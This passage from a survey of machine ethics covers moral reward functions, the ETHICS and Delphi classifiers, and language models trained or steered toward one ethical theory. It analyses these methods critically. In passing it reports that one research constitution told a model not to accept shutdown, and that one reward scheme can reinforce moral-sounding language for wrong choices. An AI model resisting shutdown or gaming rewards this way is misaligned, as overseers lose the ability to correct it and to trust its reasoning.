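The equality reward looks more like a distributive principle than a virtue. It compares two agents' payoffs, as a social welfare function does, regardless of how they came about. An agent scores 0.4 whether it cheats its partner or is cheated, although a fair person would see a great difference between the two.

The equality reward is also extreme as a distributive principle. Two defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each and two cooperators get 3 each, but both outcomes score 1, so it is unsurprising that pairs of equality agents defected half the time. Giving both outcomes the same score violates the Pareto condition, and few egalitarians would accept the principle without also giving some weight to welfare. In these experiments, the equality agents produced less equality than the cooperators, mainly because they had not finished learning.

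The kindness reward is equivalent to an unconditional duty to cooperate. Suppose we encode that duty by giving an agent −5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Adding 5 in every round produces the kindness reward, and adding a constant to every round doesn't change which policy is best. Tennant and colleagues describe kindness as an internal norm and their deontological rule as an external one, but neither formula represents where the norm comes from.

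The two agents sometimes behave differently. Against an opponent programmed to always defect, the kindness agent kept cooperating, while the deontological agent defected in half the runs because its rule doesn't apply to defectors. The difference comes from the rule's condition, and a designer could add the same condition to the reward for kindness.

The kindness reward also does not depend on what happens to the other player. In these games, cooperating always helps her. If the designer swapped the labels of the two moves, the agent would harm her just as reliably and earn the same 5 points.

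### A programme for virtuous agents

Ghasemi and Crowley object that rules break down in ambiguous or changing situations and do not build lasting habits, while a single reward hides the trade-offs between values and invites agents to game it. They want designers to treat virtues as dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or surroundings change. Their paper reports no experiments, and other researchers have tested its proposals only in part:

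| Proposal | Closest test so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Learn virtues by observing imperfect exemplars | Stenseke's agents copy the traits of higher scorers | Whether agents can pick up virtues from exemplars with different aims |
| Give each virtue its own reward | Tennant and colleagues' mixed agent | It adds the two virtues into one number, which is what the proposal is meant to avoid |
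| Pull the policy towards a virtuous prior | Vishwanath and Omlin's bribery game | How to choose the prior and λ in a complex task |
| Draw on other traditions, such as Confucian role obligations or Daoist restraint | None that Ghasemi and Crowley cite | How to turn them into rewards or constraints |

They also sketch an architecture in which a filter removes forbidden actions and a router then chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one. The filter brings back the rules they criticise, and choosing between the policies requires much of the practical wisdom that the design was supposed to provide. They suggest that the router could learn when to switch by interacting with other agents, but this is still a hypothesis.

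To measure whether a disposition lasts, they propose changing an agent's partners or reversing its incentives after training. Tennant and colleagues' pairings don't test this, because each pair learned from scratch. Such a test must also specify whether the agent keeps learning. If it doesn't, its policy stays the same however the rewards change, so that stability is little evidence of good character. If it keeps learning, the officer in the earlier example, with λ at 5, goes from refusing 80% of bribes to 40% when their value rises from 1 to 5.

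Ghasemi and Crowley wonder whether any of these methods avoids reducing ethics to a single number. Affinity-based learning does not avoid this, since the agent still maximises E[R] − λL.

### Motive

Such tests can rule out some motives. If an official refuses bribes only when a supervisor is watching, honesty isn't her reason. But passing doesn't establish that the motive is good, because someone with a different motive might pass too. A designer could distinguish the utilitarian agent from the kindness agent with a game in which cooperating lowers the total payoff. No game would distinguish the kindness agent from one with an unconditional duty to cooperate, because the same policies are best for both.

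Looking inside the agent doesn't always help either. Each of Tennant and colleagues' agents stores eight numbers: the expected rewards for cooperating and for defecting after each of the four possible pairs of moves. The kindness agent cooperates because the expected reward for cooperating is higher than the one for defecting, and none of the eight numbers represents the other player's good.

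## Classifiers trained on judgments labelled by theory

A designer who cannot write an ethical theory as a formula can instead train a classifier on judgments labelled according to the theory, if she can find labels that really follow from it.

### The ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced this method with ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in English. Paid online workers wrote most of them, in five parts:

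| Part | What people wrote | What the label records | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A request with possible excuses, or a role with supposed duties | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable | 25,000 |
| Virtue ethics | A scene that shows a character trait, and other traits that it does not show | Whether the scene shows a given trait | 40,000 |
| Utilitarianism | Scenarios ranked by how pleasant they are for the person in them | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | 23,000 pairs |
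| Justice | Reasons for treating someone differently, or claims about what someone deserves | Whether the reason or claim is reasonable | 27,000 |
| Commonsense morality | First-person accounts, about half of them from Reddit | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way | 21,000 |

In one deontology example, someone asks another person to walk a dog. Having walked it half an hour ago is a reasonable excuse, but saying that the neighbours don't walk theirs is not. Other workers checked the labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only examples with enough agreement, such as four votes out of five for deontology and three out of three for virtue.

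For utilitarianism, the model learns to give each scenario s a number U(s). If workers found s₁ more pleasant than s₂, the loss that training tries to reduce is

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The loss is 0.31 if U(s₁) is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. The other parts use yes-or-no questions, for which the standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label.

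In the deontology and virtue parts, a model scores only if it labels every example in a group of related examples correctly. The best model of 2020 got 64.1% of the deontology groups right. Each of these groups has four examples, so the model would have labelled about 89% of individual examples correctly if its errors were independent. Another test, called "hard", consists of examples that smaller models often got wrong.

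### Later scores and a Japanese version

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained a newer model, DeBERTa-v3, on three of the parts. They compared it with earlier results, including those for Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments without theory labels. Each cell gives the normal score and then the hard one, in per cent:

| Model | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Utilitarianism |
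|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 8.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2020) | 64.1 / 37.2 | 64.1 / 37.8 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (2023) | 78.0 / 59.4 | 76.3 / 50.9 | 81.6 / 73.6 |
| T5-11B, trained on 100 examples | 16.9 / 11.0 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 82.8 / 70.4 |
| Delphi, trained on 100 examples | 49.6 / 31.0 | 29.5 / 18.2 | 84.9 / 76.0 |

T5, a large general-purpose language model, needed only 100 examples to match the others on utilitarianism, but it did worse than chance on virtue. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that such models are well suited to choosing between two options. Ranking pleasant experiences also probably depends more on everyday knowledge than on understanding utilitarianism.

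*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese version of the ETHICS dataset, with 77,896 examples. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% on it, and the best of four smaller open models averaged 49.7%. GPT-4o did well on utilitarianism (93.4%) and on duties attached to roles (87.6%), but badly on excuses (53.2%) and virtue (44.5%). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably score higher.

The workers who checked the Japanese labels often disagreed about utilitarianism. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 overall but only 0.18 for the utilitarianism examples. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute this to the workers' different conceptions of well-being. They removed the examples that split the workers, which may be why GPT-4o did so well on utilitarianism. But a utilitarian machine will also have to decide the cases they removed.

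### What the labels leave out

The utilitarian labels depart furthest from their theory. The workers considered only the person in the scenario, not everyone the act affects. Hendrycks and colleagues report these scores from a model trained on the rankings:

| Scenario | U |
|---|---|
| The narrator wins $100,000 | 15.2 |
| The narrator saves a million lives | 9.3 |
| The narrator saves a thousand lives | 8.8 |
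| The narrator sees many starving people | −7.8 |
| The narrator sees one starving child | −10.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the model is sometimes insensitive to scale, but much of the fault may lie in the labels. Winning $100,000 may well be more pleasant for the narrator than saving a million people, and saving a million may not feel much better than saving a thousand. The scores are plausible estimates of the narrator's pleasure, but a machine that used them as a utilitarian reward would choose the $100,000 over saving a million people.

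Applying the model to each affected person separately and adding up the results also fails, because rankings do not determine how far apart the values of U are. Suppose an act spoils one person's evening and slightly improves three other people's. If U falls by 2 for the first person and rises by 1 for each of the others, the act scores +1. Another U with exactly the same rankings might still fall by 2 for the first person but rise by only 0.5 for each of the others, and the act would then score −0.5.

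The deontology labels cover something deontologists care about, since W. D. Ross's duties can give way to good excuses and many duties come with roles. But *Is ETHICS about ethics?* objected that followers of other theories can accept such rules too. If a teacher could get two colleagues to give their students feedback only by neglecting her own students, a utilitarian and a deontologist would disagree about what she should do, as they do about Abe's promises. Takeshita and Rzepka say that the role examples reflect agent-relativity, because the duty depends on who has the role, but none of the examples they print involves such a trade-off. The labels also omit the distinctions between doing and allowing harm and between intending and foreseeing it.

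The virtue labels record whether a scene shows a trait, not whether the trait is good or what a virtuous person would do, so a skilled con man could do very well on this test. The labels also leave out motive and lasting character. A customer who immediately returns extra change counts as honest, even if she does so only because she noticed a camera.

No part of ETHICS covers contractualism. Takeshita and colleagues mention a separate dataset, MoralExceptQA, that draws on contractualism to test when people may break a rule.

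Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded moral dilemmas and examples with low agreement, so a more careful choice of questions would not solve all of this. The exclusion makes sense for a test of shared values, but moral theories differ most on the cases people disagree about. A classifier could score 100% on every part without learning whether a deontologist would push one person in front of a trolley to save five.

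### One classifier for each theory

Takeshita and colleagues used their three classifiers to build a system that takes account of moral uncertainty. Each classifier scores a proposed act in its own way:

- The utilitarian score is U.
- For the deontological score, they put the sentence "I am a human" before the act, as if being human were a role, and take the probability that the act is permissible.
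- For the virtue score, they test the act against 695 character traits, pick the most probable one, and look up how positive the word is in SenticNet, a database of the sentiment of words.

The last step makes the score depend partly on vocabulary. When a robot tells the elderly novelist the truth about her reviews, the act may score well if the most probable trait is "honest" and badly if it is "blunt".

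They gave the theories equal credence, because about a third of philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured each one, and combined the scores by maximising expected choiceworthiness. They tested the system on the short examples in the commonsense part of ETHICS, which none of the classifiers had trained on. The utilitarian classifier was right 76.5% of the time, the deontological classifier 71.5%, the virtue classifier 77.1% and the combined system 82.3%.

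Takeshita and colleagues expected combining the classifiers to help, but the gain is weak evidence that the theories complement each other. Three classifiers with these accuracies and independent errors would reach about 84% by majority vote, even if all three were rough detectors of the same thing, such as how unpleasant a sentence sounds. Agreement with common sense is also an odd target for a moral theory, since, as Takeshita and colleagues say, a faithful utilitarian classifier should sometimes disagree with it.

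They then asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the system's answers with Delphi's on 20 pairs of acts. The students could not judge four pairs for lack of context. On the other 16, they accepted 14 of the combined system's answers and 13 of Delphi's. Delphi had the advantage of training on the commonsense examples, but a difference of one pair is very weak evidence that the combined system is better. Two of the three students thought neither system would help a non-expert deliberate, and all three thought neither would help an expert, because neither gives reasons.

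Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that non-specialists wrote the labels, that the utilitarian labels leave out everyone except the person in the scenario, and that their own evaluation was small and contained no dilemmas. They used ETHICS because they knew of no other dataset built on ethical theories, and they plan to make a better one.

### Confidence and degree of wrongness

A yes-or-no classifier produces a probability, and a designer may be tempted to read 0.9 as "very wrong" and 0.6 as "slightly wrong". The loss function shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a share q of labellers would call an act wrong and the classifier gives it a probability p. The average loss is

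−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. An ideally trained classifier therefore predicts how many people would call the act wrong, not how wrong they think it is.

Suppose 98% of labellers think it wrong to jump a queue, and 50% think it wrong to help a dying patient end her life. A machine that picks the act with the lower probability of being wrong will help the patient die rather than jump a queue. But suppose that helping her die, if wrong, is a hundred times as bad as jumping a queue. The expected wrongs are then 0.5 × 100 = 50 and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the machine should jump the queue. The classifier supplies only the probabilities, so the designer still has to work out how bad each act would be if it were wrong.

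Actual classifiers fall short even of this ideal. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' models assigned a probability of 99.7% that kicking one's dog is clearly wrong, and 97% for turning human bodies into atoms for paperclips. The paperclip figure fell to 59% when the narrator explained that someone had asked for as many paperclips as possible. The model assigned 55% to advising a woman named Lauren to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool", but 46% if her name was Ruth.

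A middling probability also does not reliably indicate that people disagree about a case. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether their models' predictions were less confident for cases that had divided Reddit users than for clear ones. In pairs containing one case of each kind, the prediction for the divisive case was the less confident one only 56% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The utilitarian scores have a similar fault, because the gap in U between two outcomes mainly reflects how predictable their ranking is. If everyone would rather find two coins than one, the loss keeps falling as the gap between those outcomes widens, just as it does when the choice is between surviving a crash and dying in it.

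Takeshita and colleagues recognise that "probability is not a choiceworthiness itself", so for theories that only rank options, they use only the order of the probabilities. But this order still reflects confidence, and it would rank queue-jumping below helping the patient die. They also describe a version with a cut-off, which counts acts at 0.6 and 0.8 as equally wrong. This avoids treating confidence as a measure of seriousness, but the machine then can't distinguish a small wrong from a serious one.

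### Delphi and its critics

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained without ethical theories on 1.7 million judgments that online workers had made about everyday situations. It takes a short description and returns a phrase such as "it's rude". It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Its answers matched the workers' labels in 92.8% of new cases, while GPT-3's matched in 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with some. Part of Delphi's advantage therefore probably came from familiarity with the kind of answer required.

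A public demonstration drew more than four million queries. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued that the whole approach was mistaken and that many of their objections also applied to ETHICS. Some of the objections concern the data. For example, Delphi classifies drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, not a moral judgment.

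Talat and colleagues developed the more basic objections in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can come close to the truth, and a scale can confirm it, but nothing comparable can confirm an average moral judgment. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgments from those places could learn it as correct. Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi merely describes opinions, because calling an act wrong means saying that people ought not to do it. They argue that moral views improve through debate, but that nobody can debate with such a model or hold it responsible. They conclude that such a model would be "unsafe at any accuracy".

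*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which examines Delphi's implicit moral philosophy, cites the related complaint that such training instills conflicting values without making any of them explicit.

The Delphi team later defended the project in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They say that Delphi predicts the judgments of particular people, mostly educated white Americans, and that publishing those judgments does not mean endorsing them. They also argue that anyone who programs moral principles must first choose them, whereas learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

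Delphi's developers accept that it picks up prejudice. They gave it about 8,000 statements that members of various groups have some human right, and it rejected 1.3% of them. The figure was 6% for groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so Delphi may have rejected some of the original statements because it read them as descriptions of the world as it is. Extra training on questions about social justice reduced the overall rejection rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. Another version of Delphi splits a case into parts, adds verdicts from ten moral principles, and looks for the judgment that best fits them all.

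The claim that Delphi only describes moral judgments is reasonable if people use it like an opinion survey. But the same article reports that the team used it to select the most morally positive sentences for stories, and mentions that other researchers have used it to steer agents away from harmful acts in text games. In these uses, Delphi's output determines what another program does, so Talat and colleagues are right that it prescribes. Adding principles to correct its prejudices may well be sensible, but somebody has to choose them, which gives up part of the neutrality that the team considers an advantage.

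Theory labels could in principle answer the objection about averages. Takeshita and colleagues note that one can check a utilitarian classifier against utilitarianism, whatever most people think. ETHICS does not allow this check, because its labels are the views that most workers shared. A dataset that allowed it would need labellers who can work out what a theory implies and record that verdict even when they find it repugnant.

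## Language models trained to reason from one theory

A language model can usually describe utilitarianism or Kant's ethics without special training, because its pretraining text includes a lot of moral philosophy. A designer who wants it to act on one theory can build on this knowledge in three ways. She can reward the model for its actions alone, reward it for both its actions and its reasoning in the theory's terms, or write the theory as a constitution and have another model revise the training answers to fit it.

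However a model is trained to reason from one theory, it can be hard to tell what it has learned. It may have learned the theory, so that its choices follow from the theory's principles even in unfamiliar cases. It may have learned only the theory's vocabulary, and use words such as "duty" more often. Or it may have learned a stereotype of the theory's followers, such as the cold utilitarian who is always ready to sacrifice someone.

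### Reasoning from a theory on request

*MoReBench* measures how well models do without such training. It includes 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories, and each prompt names the theory the model should reason from. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for each dilemma, such as considerations that a follower of the theory should raise, and weighted them by importance. Another language model checked which criteria the model's reasoning met.

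The 14 models tested in 2025, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 65.9% on Kant's theory, 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism. Scores varied widely, from 27.9% to 74.7% on virtue ethics and from 27.3% to 72.2% on contractarianism. The range was narrower on Scanlon's contractualism, from 41.3% to 72%.

The scoring credits only what a model writes out, so it favours models that write out more of their reasoning. In the benchmark's main set of 1,000 dilemmas, the largest model in a family never scored best before a correction for length. Scores on this set also barely correlated with results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, so one can't assume that newer models do better.

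These results show that many models can produce a recognisable Kantian or utilitarian argument when told to, but not which theory, if any, guides a model's choices when nobody mentions one.

### Rewarding acts

Tennant and colleagues extended their work on moral rewards in repeated games to language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). According to An and Du's *MoralReason* (2026), each prompt presents the state of a game such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model replies with a move. Separate reward functions represent utilitarian and deontological ethics. The trained model kept its moral behaviour in similar games, but An and Du think the games were too alike to show that it had learned anything general.

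One clear advantage of the method is that the model gets no reward for using moral words, so a change in its moves is more than a change in vocabulary. The weakness, as in the earlier game experiments, is that always cooperating satisfies both rewards, so only the model's response to a defector can distinguish the two theories.

### Rewarding acts and words

To train models on dilemmas in ordinary language, An and Du took 680 from MoralChoice, an existing collection, using only those where people disagreed about the right answer. Each dilemma offers two acts. An and Du prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to choose between them by reasoning from utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, and used its choices as the labels. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will be able to. Claude chose to kill him when reasoning as a utilitarian and to spare him under the other two theories.

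For each theory, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. An answer scored 3 points for choosing the labelled act, −1 for choosing the other and −3 for no clear choice. It also gained 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that came from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

| Answer | Points for the choice | Points for words | Total |
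|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled act, no listed words | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Labelled act, seven listed words | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Other act, no listed words | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Other act, seven listed words | −1 | 2 | 1 |

An and Du point out that the words can never make up for the wrong choice, since the words earn at most 1 point and the right choice earns 3. That is true when an answer with the right choice is compared with one with the wrong choice. But their training method generates four answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all four choose the same act, they get the same points for the choice, and only the words determine which answers the training reinforces. When all four choose the wrong act, the model learns to defend it in more utilitarian language.

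They tested the models on 50 other dilemmas, with a prompt that mentioned no theory. These are the scores before training and at the best point during it:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
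| Trained on virtue labels | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The utilitarian score therefore rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. These figures are not percentages of correct choices. An and Du first calculate the rate s at which the model's choices match each theory's labels, and then turn the three rates into shares that sum to 1:

share = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories).

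A small τ exaggerates differences between agreement rates. If τ is 0.1, agreement rates of 50%, 50% and 60% become shares of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, almost exactly the scores before training. No two rates can differ by more than 100 percentage points, so the utilitarian model's scores imply that τ is at most about 0.24. The original model's apparently strong preference for virtue ethics therefore reflects a lead of at most 25 percentage points in agreement rate.

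An and Du suggest that training on virtue failed because the model already leaned toward virtue ethics. This is not very convincing, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve and the score fell during training. The successes should also be read with some caution. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse, and An and Du chose its best point using the same 50 dilemmas on which they report its score.

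Still, the models' choices changed in dilemmas they had not trained on, which is hard to explain if they had learned only vocabulary. But they may have learned something simpler than a theory. In all three dilemmas that An and Du print, the first option is the less drastic one: refusing to kill the soldier, refusing to help a dying mother end her life, and ordering an armed abuser to drop his weapon instead of shooting him. In the evaluation data, Claude's deontological choice was the first option 74.7% of the time. A model could do well by choosing either the first option or the less drastic one, and swapping the order of the options would show which rule it was using.

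The labels also can't show whether a model has learned the theory or a stereotype of its followers. They record Claude's predictions of what a utilitarian would choose, so a model that copied Claude's stereotype perfectly would get a perfect score.

### Training on a constitution

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, used a method called Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. They started with Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then did the following:

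1. They wrote a constitution of ten articles for each of four outlooks. Three were consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical. The other, called "subordinate", drew on Aristotle's account of natural slaves and told the assistant to leave its ultimate goals to humans.
2. The helpful model answered a harmful request, such as one for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation.
3. A much larger model criticised the answer in the light of a constitution and rewrote it, over three rounds.
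4. They trained a copy of the helpful model on 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

For each constitution, they trained a "broad" model on many kinds of harmful request and two "narrow" models, one only on harassment and one only on illegal acts. They measured how often each model gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard safety test. They also asked each model whether it endorsed each of 360 statements about ethics, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply agreed with the theory. About half of the statements oppose the theory, so a model that endorsed every statement would agree with each theory about 50% of the time.

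Each cell gives the percentages for the broad model, the harassment model and the illegal-acts model, in that order:

| Constitution | Harmful answers | Agrees with deontology | Agrees with utilitarianism | Agrees with virtue ethics | Defers to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Consequentialist | 8 / 19 / 13 | 13 / 32 / 56 | 82 / 84 / 75 | 72 / 76 / 86 | 43 / 38 / 45 |
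| Deontological | 6 / 23 / 10 | 63 / 96 / 94 | 16 / 35 / 60 | 80 / 89 / 96 | 53 / 53 / 55 |
| Virtue | 4 / 22 / 10 | 69 / 65 / 60 | 59 / 47 / 69 | 90 / 95 / 91 | 45 / 47 / 53 |
| Subordinate | 16 / 36 / 19 | 30 / 79 / 73 | 25 / 60 / 72 | 42 / 89 / 94 | 33 / 68 / 63 |

Every constitution made the model much safer, even on kinds of requests it wasn't trained on. For example, the deontological model trained only on illegal acts gave harmful answers to 15% of requests for misinformation, down from 91% before training. But we can learn little about the theories from this, because all four constitutions recommend refusing to ruin the co-worker's reputation and differ only in their reasons.

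The statements are more informative. Del Pinal and colleagues asked whether the training only brings out a generic "good assistant". If it did, the consequentialist and deontological models should have moved in the same direction, but they mostly moved in opposite ones. The researchers conclude that each constitution brings out a distinct character, or *persona*, that the model had already learned to imitate from its original training text. Their conclusion fits the stereotype reading better than the idea that the model worked out a theory from a few hundred refusals.

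The theory's vocabulary could also explain much of the result. The narrow training covered few topics, but its answers were full of the constitution's language. The deontological answer about the co-worker contains the phrases "inviolable dignity" and "merely as means". When Del Pinal and colleagues later asked the deontological harassment model about maximising happiness, its reply included "inviolable moral constraints" and "merely as means". A model that had learned to repeat such phrases would naturally endorse statements containing similar ones.

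The judge may also have relied on vocabulary. The consequentialist and deontological models both agreed with a statement that recommended developing virtues such as courage and patience, the first because virtues have good results and the second because virtue fits with moral duty. The judge counted the consequentialist answer as rejecting virtue ethics and the deontological answer as accepting it.

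The broad deontological model agreed with deontology no more often than the untrained model did, although the narrow models' agreement rose to 96% and 94%. It rejected deontology less often than before (12% of the time instead of 26%) and agreed with utilitarianism far less. So its training seems to have taught it more about what a deontologist opposes than about what one believes. The subordinate model's figures are low for a different reason. Its broad version gave ambiguous answers to most of the statements about deference.

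The constitutions go beyond the theories in places. The virtue constitution makes the assistant's rational flourishing its ultimate good and tells it not to accept shutdown "as an act of humiliation". Its broad model had the best safety score on HarmBench, but HarmBench tests how models respond to harmful requests, not whether they would accept being switched off.

### Changing the wording

If a model has learned a theory, its verdict on an act should not depend on how someone phrases the question. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this in three small models that had no special training in an ethical theory. They wrote four scenarios, each with three questions suggesting deontology without naming it, three suggesting utilitarianism and three suggesting virtue ethics. Gemini-based programs and human annotators then translated the answers into logical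 formulas, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

Of the 36 pairs of answers for each theory, the tables show conflicts in 9 (25%) for deontology, 7 (19%) for utilitarianism and 3 (8%) for virtue ethics. Nokhiz and colleagues give averages of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, which do not match their own tables. Their headline figure of 78% comes from one scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

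In that scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One question is whether the lie is morally correct, given that it violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another is whether telling her the truth would be morally correct, given that it would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Someone who followed W. D. Ross could find both duties relevant and still have a settled view about which is stronger here.

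Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. In one pair, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in the first answer, and on weighing honesty against harm and long-term effects in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the formulas "do not completely align", but a person could accept both answers. The study still gives some reason to suspect that models favour whichever consideration the question mentions. A better test would ask about the same act each time, changing only the wording, and would include models trained on a theory.

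### Steering between two theories

A designer can also change how a model reasons without any further training, by altering its internal signals as it writes. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, developed a method for moving a model between utilitarianism and deontology:

1. They find the attention heads, parts of the network that combine information from different words, whose outputs best predict the utilitarian and deontological labels in ETHICS.
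2. In the same layer, they find the units most closely aligned with the output word for each theory, such as "deontology".
3. Where the two theories share heads but use different units, they block the signal from those heads to the units of the unwanted theory.
4. For finer control, they identify one direction in the model's internal state for each theory. The user sets weights α_U and α_D that sum to 1, and the method makes the smallest change to the state that satisfies

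s_D − s_U = log(α_D / α_U),

where s_U and s_D measure how far the state points in each direction.

A setting of 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological, for example, requires s_D to be 1.39 below s_U. Yuan and colleagues report that the method reliably produced the requested balance in three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and largely preserved their general abilities.

Yuan and colleagues mainly measured the balance between the theories in the model's vocabulary. One measure counts an answer as utilitarian if it mentions "utilitarian" or "utilitarianism" and not the deontological equivalents. The other compares the probabilities that the model continues the words "From a" with one theory's name or the other's. They prefer this second measure to asking another model for a rating because it gives a clean, continuous score. However, a model could begin "From a utilitarian perspective" and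 then recommend the same act as before. The method also uses the theories' names to choose which units to block, so it is unsurprising that blocking those units changes how often the names appear.

It could still help answer the harder question. If steering changed which act the model recommended, even in answers that named no theory, the blocked signals would affect more than the model's choice of words.

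### Tests that would tell the readings apart

To distinguish a theory from a stereotype, a tester needs cases where they recommend different acts. The wounded soldier can supply some if we add numbers. Suppose he would kill four people if he fought again, and a utilitarian counts only deaths:

| Chance that he fights again | Expected deaths if spared | Deaths if killed | Utilitarian verdict | Ruthless stereotype |
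|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 | Spare him | Kill him |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | Either | Kill him |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | Kill him | Kill him |

A model that has learned the theory should change its choice at about 25%, and that threshold should move if he would kill two people or ten. A model that has learned the stereotype will choose to kill him every time. One that has learned only the vocabulary will mention the greatest good in every answer but choose as it did before training. The original dilemma doesn't include these numbers, so Claude's label can't show which of the three the model has learned.

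The stereotypical deontologist follows rules rigidly and refuses to do anything drastic. Suppose a lifeguard can reach a drowning swimmer in time only by ignoring a sign that forbids running. Most deontologists would say that her duty to the swimmer matters more than the sign, but the stereotypical one would obey the sign and walk. A tester should also include cases in which doing nothing breaks a promise, so that a model can't succeed just by choosing the more passive option.

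A model that imitates a stereotypical utilitarian should also pick up traits that utilitarianism does not imply, perhaps a dislike of poetry or a blunt writing style. If training on utilitarian answers about harassment also changed a model's taste in poetry, that would be good evidence that it was imitating a kind of person.

Some of these tests need a more definite theory than the constitutions provide. The consequentialist constitution allows total or average welfare, extra weight for the worse off, and either actual or expected consequences. If the model trained on it chooses the larger settlement in the earlier planning case, nobody can grade the answer until the designer chooses between total and average welfare.

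## How scale and normalisation give each theory its weight

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right may not want to train her machine on only one. Several philosophers recommend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. On this rule, the designer scores each option under every theory, weights each score by her credence in the theory, and picks the option with the highest total. Takeshita and colleagues combined their classifiers this way. In an MDP, Ecoffet and Lehman point out, she can simply use the reward

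R(s, a, s′) = C₁W₁(s, a, s′) + C₂W₂(s, a, s′) + …,

where Cᵢ is her credence in theory i and Wᵢ is its choiceworthiness function, and then train the agent in the ordinary way.

The rule takes into account how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a diner who thinks that animals may have rights but probably do not. She should probably still avoid the factory-farmed chicken, because she gives up little if animals have no rights and avoids a serious wrong if they do.

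Suppose the designer of the double trolley agent has equal credence in the utilitarian view that counts deaths and in the means-weighted view:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Means-weighted score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | **−1.5** |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

With the original scores, the agent switches. Multiplying the means-weighted scores by k gives pushing a score of −(1 + 4k)/2, switching −(2 + k)/2 and doing nothing −5/2. The agent therefore pushes when k is below 1/3, switches when k is between 1/3 and 3, and does nothing when k is above 3.

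The unit of a theory's scores is arbitrary, so multiplying them all by any positive constant k leaves the theory unchanged, and no deontologist can say which k is correct.

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated the problem in a simpler trolley case, in which switching kills one person and doing nothing kills several. They scored switching under deontology at −1 in one version and −10 in another. With five people on the main track, the agent stops switching when its credence in deontology exceeds 80% in the first version and 29% in the second.

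Closely related theories, such as the total and average views of welfare, can be just as hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues quote Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If one unit of total welfare counts the same as one unit of average welfare, the rule recommends the policy unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% sure that the average view is right. If the units are instead made to agree in some vastly larger population, the average view determines almost every real decision.

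### Equalising the range or the variance

One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores before adding them. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same gap between its best and worst options. This is *range normalisation*:
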